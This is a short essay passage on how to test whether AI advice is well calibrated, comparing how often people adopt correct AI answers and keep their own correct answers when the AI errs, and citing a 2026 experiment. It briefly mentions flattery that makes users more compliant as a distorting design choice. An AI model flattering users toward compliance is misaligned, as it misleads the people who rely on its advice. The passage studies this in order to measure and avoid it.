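A better test is to have people answer a question, give them advice of known quality, and have them answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs, measured how often people who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer when it was correct, and how often they kept their own correct answer when it was wrong. A blanket warning would tend to lower the first rate and raise the second, while flattery that made people more compliant would do the reverse. A design choice that improves calibration should raise at least one rate without lowering the other.

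Developers should still ask users whether they are satisfied, because people don't benefit from accurate advice if they refuse to listen to it. But if satisfaction falls while both other measures rise, developers should keep the change and work on the tone.
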